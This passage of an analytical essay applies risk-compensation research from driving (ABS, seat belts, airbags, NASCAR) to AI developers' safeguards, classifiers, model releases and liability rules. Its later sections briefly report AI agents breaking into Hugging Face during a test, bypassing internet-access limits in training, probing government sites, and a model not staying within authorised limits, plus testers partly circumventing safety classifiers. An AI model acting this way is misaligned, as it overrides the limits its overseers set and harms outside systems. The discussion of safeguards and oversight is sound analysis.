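I think these criticisms are strong enough to reject near-full offset as a finding about the 1960s standards, but they don't show that drivers never compensate. In a well-known thought experiment, the government bans seat belts and makes carmakers fit a metal spike to the steering wheel, pointing at the driver's chest, and nearly everyone would slow down in response.

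### The Munich taxis

The best-designed test of risk compensation in driving used anti-lock brakes. A driver who brakes too hard can lock the wheels, and the car then skids and won't steer. When a wheel is about to lock, anti-lock brakes release and reapply its brake many times a second, so the driver can still steer.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, so that the more careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

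The two groups crashed at about the same overall rate, though in different ways. An earlier analysis of German crashes had predicted that putting anti-lock brakes in every car could cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. Taken at face value, these results mean the taxi drivers fully offset the brakes' expected benefit. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

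The same number of crashes can cause different amounts of harm. Evans argues in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the brakes probably reduced harm overall, because the crashes they seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they prevented. Evans worked for General Motors, which sold cars with anti-lock brakes. Gerald Wilde, the psychologist who proposed risk homeostasis, reported that severity did not differ between the two groups.

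Chance could also hide a real difference. If two equal groups of taxis had 750 crashes between them, for example, random variation could easily make their crash counts differ by 15% in either direction. A test of that size could fail to detect the entire benefit that the German analysis predicted, so a finding of no difference would be consistent with anything from full compensation to almost none.

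Some of the offset may also have come from other drivers. Evans compared seven 1992 General Motors models, which had anti-lock brakes, with their 1991 versions, which didn't. On wet roads, the newer cars were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, so its crash rate could stay the same even if its driver took no extra risks.

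### Anti-lock brakes and stability control

Studies found that in the early 1990s, ordinary American cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and, on wet roads, with other vehicles. But they were about 28% more likely to be in a fatal run-off-road crash, and the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero.

Drivers with better brakes might have taken curves faster. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tested this in two experiments. In the first, it lent people instrumented cars for two months and compared their driving during a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without them. In the second, it observed drivers who didn't know they were in a study. Maheshri and Winston point out that people may drive more carefully in a car that records them, but that objection doesn't apply to the second experiment.

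Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, report that this research programme found little evidence of more aggressive driving. The main problem it found was that owners didn't know how to use the brakes. Many people had learned to pump the pedal on a slippery road, which makes anti-lock brakes less effective. Others might release the pedal when it vibrated. Drivers who braked hard and jerked the wheel could also steer off the road, whereas a car with locked wheels would have gone straight.

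A British study by TRL, a transport research organisation, also supports this explanation. It found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even if they knew about the system, and suggested that younger men might be better able to press the pedal hard enough. Women and older men aren't the groups one would expect to respond to better brakes by driving recklessly.

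According to Kahane and Dang, Harless and Hoffer found that the early increase in run-off-road crashes occurred almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with anti-lock brakes had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while other drivers had 11% fewer. By 1996 to 1998, the increase among drinking drivers had disappeared. Drinking drivers may be especially bad at using an unfamiliar brake, or especially willing to take risks, or both.

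The change in crashes as drivers gained experience helps separate the two explanations. The offset should have grown as drivers learned what the brakes could do if they were compensating for a real improvement, but the harm should have shrunk if they were misusing the brakes. Kahane and Dang found that, over the longer period from 1995 to 2007, the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars was 9%, about a third of the early estimate. This suggests that misuse was important, although drivers who had overrated the brakes might also have become more careful once they knew better. Kahane and Dang could not convincingly explain the remaining 9%.

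Electronic stability control has a much better record. It brakes individual wheels when a car starts to slide away from the direction the driver is steering. The table shows Kahane and Dang's estimates for anti-lock brakes, and an earlier NHTSA study's estimates of the effect of adding stability control to a vehicle that already has anti-lock brakes. "Light trucks" includes vans and SUVs.

| Type of crash | Anti-lock brakes | Adding stability control |
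|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes, cars | −1% | −14% |
| All fatal crashes, light trucks | +1% | −28% |
| Fatal run-off-road, cars | +9% | −36% |
| Fatal run-off-road, light trucks | +6% | −70% |
| All crashes, cars | −6% | −8% |
| All crashes, light trucks | −8% | −10% |

The contrast fits the idea that people compensate more for safety they can feel. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working when braking hard in the rain, and may then follow other cars more closely. Stability control rarely activates until the driver has made a mistake, so a careful driver may hardly notice it.

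But stability control also prevents skids unrelated to braking, so it might reduce fatal crashes more than anti-lock brakes do even if drivers responded to neither. To calculate its offset, we would need to know how many crashes it would have prevented if drivers hadn't changed their behaviour. The estimates show only that any offset was far from full. They were also early, based on data up to 2004, and NHTSA planned to update them.

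Anti-lock brakes also look better in the figures for all crashes, which fell by 6% to 8%. If drivers used the brakes to take more risks, this offset only part of the safety benefit for crashes overall. It could have offset the whole benefit only for fatal crashes.

### Seat belts and the drivers who wear them

Researchers' estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths differ by a factor of four or more. Maheshri and Winston report estimates of 40% to 60% from crash tests and studies of police crash reports, but about 10% from studies of whole states. They attribute the difference to bias in the first two methods, which can't measure how belts change the number of crashes.

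Police crash reports cover only people who crashed. Suppose belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, but people who wear them crash twice as often. A study of crash reports would correctly find that belted drivers were half as likely to die in each crash, but would miss that their risk of dying per mile was unchanged. Comparing a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car has the same flaw.

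Cohen and Einav (2003) avoided this problem by using the different dates on which American states made seat belts compulsory. They compared changes in belt use and deaths in states whose laws had changed with those in other states, and found that belts reduced total deaths, but by much less than NHTSA had assumed. According to Maheshri and Winston, an update by Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2024), with 22 more years of data and a newer statistical method, gave results consistent with the 2003 study.

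Riskier driving probably does not explain the whole gap between 45%, a typical crash-test figure, and 10%. To offset more than three quarters of the benefit of belts, belted drivers would need to have about 64% more potentially fatal crashes per mile than they would without belts. Such a large change should also increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Cohen and Einav looked for signs of compensating behaviour and found no significant support for it.

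Differences between drivers who choose to wear belts and those who don't could explain much of the gap. Suppose half of drivers are cautious and the other half are three times as likely to die. Belts halve the wearer's risk of death, and nobody drives differently when belted. If a new law persuades only the cautious half to wear belts, total deaths fall by 12.5%. An analyst who assumed that the new belt wearers were typical drivers would conclude that belts cut the risk of death by 25% instead of 50%, and might attribute the difference to belted drivers taking less care.

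This is a realistic concern. Maheshri and Winston cite evidence that people who wear seat belts are less likely to speed or drive while impaired. In 1995, about a third of Americans still didn't wear seat belts, even though 49 states had laws requiring them.

Maheshri and Winston also point to national trends. Belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by roughly 2%. The rise in belt use should have reduced deaths among people in cars by about 14% if belts cut each wearer's risk by 45%, or by about 2% if they cut it by 10%. The smaller estimate fits better, but the comparison is weak. Americans drove more miles in 2023, smartphones had become common, and many of the dead were pedestrians or motorcyclists. As with Peltzman's projection, we don't know what would have happened to deaths if belt use had stayed the same.

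### Airbags

Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road safety research centre, asked whether airbags that cut the risk of injury in a given accident by 25% would cut the fatality rate by 25%. That depends on how many more accidents drivers have. If they have 20% more, their risk falls by only 10%, and if they have a third more, it doesn't fall at all.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied drivers in Washington State with and without airbags and anti-lock brakes. More safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the devices, so a simple comparison would have made the devices look more effective than they were. After allowing for this, Winston and colleagues found no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had fully offset the extra safety by making faster trips.

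The result is less decisive than it sounds. Airbags don't prevent collisions, so we would expect no effect on collisions if drivers behaved as before. An increase would have been better evidence of compensation. Injuries are a better measure, but serious ones are so rare that a study can easily miss a moderate reduction. The correction for safety-conscious drivers also has to be right, because the estimate of how the same people would have done without the devices depends on it. Twenty years later, Maheshri and Winston cautiously described the finding as an increase in risky driving that "appeared to offset" the early devices.

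### Cars that share the driving

People can compensate for newer driver-assistance systems by paying less attention instead of driving faster. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash seems imminent. *Partial automation* steers and controls speed for long stretches, but the driver must keep watching the road. If partial automation halved the chance that a glance at a phone ends in a crash, a driver who looked at the phone twice as often would have the same overall risk of a phone-related crash as before.

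In July 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, based on studies of Nissan and BMW vehicles. In separate month-long studies published that September, drivers were more likely to do other things while using Volvo's system, and Tesla drivers adapted their behaviour to the timing of the car's attention warnings. The attention studies were small, and drivers who look away more often while the car is steering aren't necessarily more likely to crash.

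A 2025 study by Maheshri, Winston and a colleague used a larger natural experiment. Carmakers introduced driver-assistance features at different times on different versions of otherwise identical models. The study used text-matching software to link vehicle and accident records for each version, and compared how accident rates changed as the features arrived. Its data included cars that never crashed, so it avoided the main problem with police reports.

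Maheshri and Winston cite that study as credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because driver assistance includes emergency braking, which may prevent many crashes even if steering for an inattentive driver prevents few. People who pay more for a better-equipped version may also drive differently, although comparing changes over time removes the effect of any differences that stay constant.

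Maheshri and Winston expect fully automated cars to make such research easier, because the passenger no longer chooses the speed. The company that programs the car chooses it instead, so risk compensation could happen through a software update or a decision to operate in worse weather, and a study of passengers' behaviour would miss it.

### Where extra speed is worth the most

If Trammell is right that people compensate most for safety inventions where fear holds them back most, racing drivers should compensate more than ordinary drivers, who might get home only a minute sooner by taking the same risk.

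Two studies of NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, found the predicted behaviour. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) compared races over many years as the cars became safer, and found that drivers raced more recklessly when a crash was less likely to hurt them. Pope and Tollison (2010) compared races before and after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint in 2001. Crashes became more common, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared.

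In Pope and Tollison's study, the offset was therefore partial for the drivers' own injuries. Crashes can also hurt other people, so the offset for everyone at the track may have been larger. Selection is less of a problem than in studies of car buyers, because every driver had to wear the restraint. But NASCAR changed its cars, tracks and rules over these years, and some of those changes could have affected the number of crashes.

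These results only partly support Trammell's explanation. Racing drivers did compensate, and taxi drivers, who presumably earn more if they finish trips sooner, may have compensated fully. Ordinary drivers in Cohen and Einav's study showed no clear sign of compensating. But if compensation depended only on the value of speed, racing drivers should have compensated more than taxi drivers, and the injury figures suggest the opposite.

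The type of device may explain this. A neck restraint makes a crash less harmful, but the driver still loses the race and the team still has to repair the car. Anti-lock brakes can prevent the crash, and with it the injury, the lost race and the repairs. In the speed formula above, suppose injury is only half of a driver's loss from a crash, and repair bills and lost time are the rest. A device that halves the injury then reduces the total loss by a quarter. The driver goes 10% faster instead of 26%, and the risk of injury falls by 39% instead of 21%.

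Visibility doesn't explain the pattern by itself either. Drivers feel a seat belt on every trip, yet the state-level evidence for compensation is weak. A belt doesn't help a car stop or turn, so it gives the driver no new ability to exploit. Anti-lock brakes and stability control both make a car easier to control, but drivers can notice anti-lock brakes and easily overlook stability control.

Researchers could test Trammell's argument directly by giving the same device to drivers who gain different amounts from speed. For example, they could repeat the Munich experiment with some taxi drivers paid by the trip and others by the hour, and record their speeds as well as their crashes. If the argument is right, the drivers paid by the trip should give up more of the safety gain by driving faster.

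## What AI developers did when safeguards became cheaper

Nobody can randomly assign safeguards to AI developers, as researchers assigned anti-lock brakes to Munich taxi drivers. But the drawbacks of some safeguards have been measured, and there is a public record of what developers released. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back powerful hacking abilities for safety reasons, then released models with new safeguards within months.

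### What safety training does to reasoning

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability a model loses when it learns to refuse harmful requests. They took s1.1-32B, an open model trained to work through problems in writing before it answers, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests with suitable responses. They used two sets of responses, SafeChain, which contained long reasoning, and DirectRefusal, which contained a short stock thought and a refusal.

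The table shows average scores on three sets of maths and science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by 0.24 points for each point by which harmful answers fell. Moving from SafeChain to DirectRefusal lowered it by another 0.79 points for each further point. We would expect this pattern if the frontier bows outward. But results from two training sets don't rule out a better method, and the model trained on DirectRefusal reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training.

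Some results are clearly inside the frontier. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4% and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so the original model was better on both measures.

The training itself took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was large but the tax in development resources was tiny. The harmful-answer score is also a poor measure of the probability of a disaster, since Huang and colleagues illustrate a harmful question with a request for a Spanish swear word.

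Other researchers have tried to reduce this tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that, before safety training starts, freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026), which defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, proposes training on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that can be checked automatically.

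That definition leaves out how much safety the developer gained, so a small tax can mean that a method is efficient or that it does very little. On a third model in Huang and colleagues' study, SafeChain reduced the science score by only one point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Classifiers that became cheaper to run

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate system to monitor it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described AI classifiers that read users' requests and Claude's answers, and block material that could help someone make weapons, such as chemical weapons. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic noted that the increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically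 significant.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a series of replacements. The first used a single classifier that reads requests and answers together. The second put a smaller classifier in front of the large one and passed on only about 10% of traffic. The final system starts with a check of the model's internal activity that needs almost no extra compute, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

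| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs about 1% of the computing used to run the model. It also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two rates come from different tests. In the paper's own comparison, the older system refused 0.073% of queries, so the fall was about 32%. The saving in computing is much better established than the reduction in refusals.

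The table also shows that the researchers first accepted 50% more computation in exchange for better protection. The two-stage system then cut computation by more than 80% with about the same protection. The final system cut it by a further factor of eight and did better in tests of its protection, but it refused slightly more queries than the two-stage system. The researchers therefore used most of the later gains to reduce computation, without giving up safety.

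Those savings could still lead to more use. With a fixed number of chips, cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% would let Anthropic answer about 22% more queries. If it did, total expected harm would rise unless the risk per query fell by at least 18%. Tests of the classifiers don't measure that risk, because it also depends on how many people want to cause harm and what they could do with an answer.

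These four systems use different technology, so comparing them mostly shows how the frontier moved. To find its slope at any one time, we would need results from the same system at several levels of strictness. Sharma and colleagues mention an early prototype that prioritized protection and refused far more requests. But it used a larger model and different rules, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of strictness alone.

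### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason the company did not make the model generally available. According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this decision.

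Anthropic instead let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, they included 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others. Anthropic gave them $100 million in free credits, after which they paid $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

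In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but hoped eventually to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It said this would require better safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later, on 9 June. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but classifiers screen Fable for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When they detect one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release", and that they activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

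For most users, the safety tax is close to zero. It is much higher for biologists, because Opus 4.8 answers most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Business customers also have to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days, a drawback that benchmarks don't measure. This arrangement resembles Gooen's proposal to reserve expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks, except that nearly all the burden falls on users who need help with biology and chemistry.

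Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. As long as the classifiers work, the new model adds little to the risk of cyberattacks while being more useful for other work. But the classifiers may not always work. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way around them in a short period of testing, and Anthropic thinks it probably can't rule out such methods completely.

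Anthropic said it made the safeguards stricter than it would have liked so that it could release the model sooner, and promised to reduce false alarms later. Users would see fewer refusals whether Anthropic built a better classifier or made the existing one less strict. A better classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones would move the frontier outward, while loosening the existing one would move Anthropic along the frontier and reduce safety.

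On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government applied export controls to both new models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access on 1 July.

### What would have happened without the safeguards

Anthropic's statements in April suggest that the safeguards made the public release possible. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also described it that way, noting that in less than three months Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version. On this reading, the safeguards let the company make a release it had considered too dangerous, much as the Davy lamp let mine owners open gassy seams.

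But releasing a model with safeguards may still be better than not releasing it. Most of Fable 5's users want help with programming, research or office work, and the release gave them a much better model for it. If the remaining risk is small enough, people who care about both the benefits and the risk should welcome the release, even if it is a little more dangerous than continuing to restrict access.

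It is also possible that Anthropic would have released a similar model without these safeguards, perhaps after a few more months of pressure from rivals. In that case, the release was coming anyway, and the safeguards made it safer. Whether Anthropic would have done so matters a great deal, as an example with made-up hazards shows. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.01 under restricted access, 0.20 under general release without safeguards, and 0.03 under general release with safeguards.

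| Without the safeguards, Anthropic would have | Two-year hazard without them | Two-year hazard with them |
|---|---|---|
| Kept access restricted | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Restricted access for a year, then released | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Released immediately | 0.40 | 0.06 |

Although the safeguards perform equally well in all three rows, they triple the hazard in the first and cut it by 71% and 85% in the others. They lowered the expected hazard if there was more than about an 11% chance that Anthropic would have released immediately, and if it would otherwise have kept access restricted. In the middle row, they look harmful for the first year, when the hazard is 0.03 instead of 0.01, and beneficial only after the second year.

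We can't tell which row is closest to the truth. Anthropic's promise to wait for safeguards is some evidence for the first, but the policy behind it was voluntary and the company could have changed its mind. Other things changed between April and June. Fable 5 costs 60% less per token than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to serve many customers. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, but didn't report in its launch post how much computing they use. We know that this kind of safeguard became cheaper and that Anthropic released a more powerful model behind it, but we don't know whether the lower cost caused the release.

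Without this comparison, nobody can calculate how much of the safety gain Anthropic used for performance. Nor can anyone tell whether the safeguards made the world safer or more dangerous just from knowing that they block most harmful requests and that a public release followed.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra looks more like a planned release that safeguards made safer. In early August 2026, OpenAI called Astra an upcoming model. It also said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI responded by expanding its tests of safeguards and security controls.

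On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards for such a model, whereas Anthropic's policy had not required the company to withhold Mythos Preview.

Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections against harmful cyber actions as significantly stronger. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had slowed the release to add safety testing. The strongest hacking functions remained limited to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI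 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that OpenAI warned customers its safeguards might flag legitimate work.

Before it had finished the safeguards, OpenAI seems to have decided to release Astra, but not when or in what form. If so, the safeguards reduced the risk of the general release. They may also have made it happen sooner, because OpenAI could have needed longer to meet its own requirements with worse safeguards.

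Future safety progress could affect the two parts of Astra differently. The general version is already on sale, so better protections would mostly make it safer, apart from the effect of any growth in use. Caution still limits performance in the restricted functions, so Trammell's argument implies that risk compensation would be greatest there. OpenAI might offer these functions to many more people if it could detect criminals better. Anthropic already plans to widen access to Mythos 5.

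### Whether developers are holding back

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, which weakens one objection to Trammell's argument, namely that AI developers show no meaningful restraint and so have little caution to relax when safety improves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

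A longer pause may have followed. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, from Reuters, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

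These decisions show some restraint, but Trammell's argument holds only if fear of disaster keeps performance far below the level a developer would otherwise choose. A two-week pause is only 4% of a year. After a 24-hour review of whether Mythos Preview was safe to use internally, Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Restricting the model therefore cost Anthropic sales, but its own researchers could still use it. In the system card that explains the restriction, Anthropic calls it alarming that the world seems on course for superhuman AI without stronger ways to keep the industry safe.

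OpenAI may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for reasons other than fear of disaster. Customers don't want an agent that ignores the limits they set, so the model may have been a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Further break-ins could bring lawsuits and new regulation. If OpenAI shelved the model for these reasons, fixing the problem would improve both safety and performance, so the company could be on the rising part of its frontier.

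The September pause is the clearest case where safety progress could speed up development. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Suppose those safeguards would take six months to develop, and outside researchers find a way to develop them in two. OpenAI could then restart four months earlier. If it required the same level of safety in either case, the earlier restart would be the only gain. If the new method also worked better than OpenAI required, training would be safer too.

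In February 2026, Semafor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) reported that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its decision two months later to restrict Mythos Preview is consistent with this change, because a company can limit who uses a model and still develop the next one.

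The change also affects what safety research would do at Anthropic. Under the old pledge, a missing safeguard could stop development, and inventing it would let development resume. Under the new policy, if a competitor is close behind, Anthropic may continue with or without the safeguard. Inventing it would then make development safer but not faster. There would be less risk compensation, but only because Anthropic would already be taking the risk.

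## How caps, standards and liability divide the gains

A company can't drop a law the way Anthropic could drop its own pledge to stop development. A government might limit how capable a system can be, require a minimum level of safety, or make developers pay for the harm they cause. Two of these rules can allow the same system today but have very different effects once safety research moves the frontier.

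In Trammell's model, a single developer avoids disaster with probability e^(−C/S), where C is capability and S is safety work, and receives C + 1 if it succeeds. Suppose S rises from 4 to 10.

| Rule | Capability, S = 4 | Survival, S = 4 | Capability, S = 10 | Survival, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.47 | 9 | 0.41 |
| Capability of at most 3 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Survival of at least 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 | 7.5 | 0.47 |
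| Liability for an outside loss of 2 | 1 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.50 |

At S = 4, the cap and the minimum standard both allow what the developer would have chosen anyway. After the advance, the cap turns the whole gain into safety, while the minimum standard lets the developer take it all as capability. The minimum standard still keeps survival from falling to 0.41, as it would have without it.

Liability makes the developer safer at both points, but survival still falls as S rises. If P is the probability of survival and the developer must pay 2 after a disaster, its expected payoff is

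P·(C + 1) − 2·(1 − P) = P·(C + 3) − 2.

The final 2 is the same whatever the developer does, so it doesn't affect the choice. Liability therefore has the same effect as raising k, the value of life without the technology, from 1 to 3. More safety work lowers this developer's survival whenever k is positive. Damages would have to rise from 2 to 6.5 to keep survival at 0.78 when S reaches 10, which might happen if more capable systems caused bigger disasters.

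The developer must also be able to pay. If it could cover only half the loss after a disaster, survival would be 0.61 at S = 4 and 0.45 at S = 10. Compulsory insurance could cover the rest, but it would make the developer more careful only if the premium depended on the risk the developer took.

### Negligence and the tugs without radios

Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays for an accident only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. What counts as reasonable can change with technology, so a new safety device may become compulsory without a new law.

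The best-known example is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. The tugs' owner hadn't supplied radios and the masters' own sets weren't working, so they missed the forecasts. The owner argued at trial that the weather had shown no sign of trouble until the tugs were far past the breakwater (*The T.J. Hooper*, S.D.N.Y. 1931).

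Although only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, Judge Learned Hand held another owner liable for tugs without working radios, because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so an industry can't set its own standard of care. The barges were also unfit for the voyage, so the tugs' owner had to pay only half of the barge owner's loss. Strictly, the court found the tugs unseaworthy rather than negligent, but later courts have widely cited the case on negligence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington court found eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people that young.

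This kind of rule makes companies adopt cheap safeguards, but it may not stop them from using the safeguards to do more. If a court required Trammell's developer to use the methods behind S = 10 but didn't review its choice of capability, the developer would choose a capability of 9 and the probability of survival would be 0.41. Hand considered how the tugs behaved as well as what they carried, and concluded that a prudent master who heard the evening forecast would have turned back. But a court would find it harder to say how many voyages a tug company should make in a year, or how capable an AI system should be.

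### Who gains from a better safeguard

How a court measures care also affects whether companies want better safeguards. Take the firm that reviewed each AI task for 6.9 minutes at $1 a minute and missed 25% of the errors. Each task carried $20 of expected damage before review. A new tool then halves the time needed to catch any given share of errors.

| Legal rule | Review time with the tool | Errors missed |
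|---|---|---|
| At least 6.9 minutes of review | 6.9 minutes | 6% |
| At least 75% of errors caught | 3.5 minutes | 25% |
| Firm pays for all damage | 5.2 minutes | 12.5% |

The first rule gives the most safety if the firm buys the tool, but the firm has no reason to buy it. The tool wouldn't shorten its reviews, and the firm owes nothing for missed errors as long as it meets the standard. The second rule saves the firm about $3.50 a task but gives customers no extra safety. The third, *strict liability*, splits the gain between the firm and its customers, saving the firm about $4.20 a task and halving the number of errors that get through.

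Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, recommend basing the negligence standard mainly on the safety a company achieves rather than on what it spends, so that whoever pays for an innovation can benefit from it. They favour strict liability when the party causing the harm is the one who could adopt a safer technology. The published version (Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni, 2014) adds that courts should adjust the standard up or down depending on whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm. For *double-impact* innovations, which change both the cost of prevention and the chance of an accident, *Innovation and diffusion in risky industries under liability law* finds that how strict liability compares with negligence depends on the type of innovation and on how the regulator behaves.

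Courts can also discourage better methods by relying on custom. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that this acts as a tax on innovators and a subsidy for those who copy conventional technology. In a medical example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a doctor who tries a new procedure departs from custom, so if it harms a patient, she may look unreasonable even if the procedure is safer on average. Hand's decision lets courts ignore custom, but he accepted that common practice is reasonable in most cases.

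### A common limit on speed

A standard that applies to one developer can't stop its rivals from racing. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) compares industry-wide rules. In the paper's scenario, three AI companies develop their systems from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any of them destroys them all, and a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

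The monthly hazard comes from having a dangerous system and from training a more capable one. Safety knowledge reduces the hazard from both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at each later level of capability by 64%. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer.

A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

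N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is about 0.083. Companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. They would count all of the hazard instead of a third of it, and delaying together wouldn't change anyone's chance of winning.

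Gan takes the main numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, companies at full speed put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then sets κ so that racing companies choose this speed, which makes the speed of the race an assumption of the model rather than a prediction.

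| Rule for all three companies | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None (5% goes to safety) | 50% | 75% |
| 25% must go to safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common research speed, 5% to safety | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Common research speed, 25% to safety | not reported | 4.1% |

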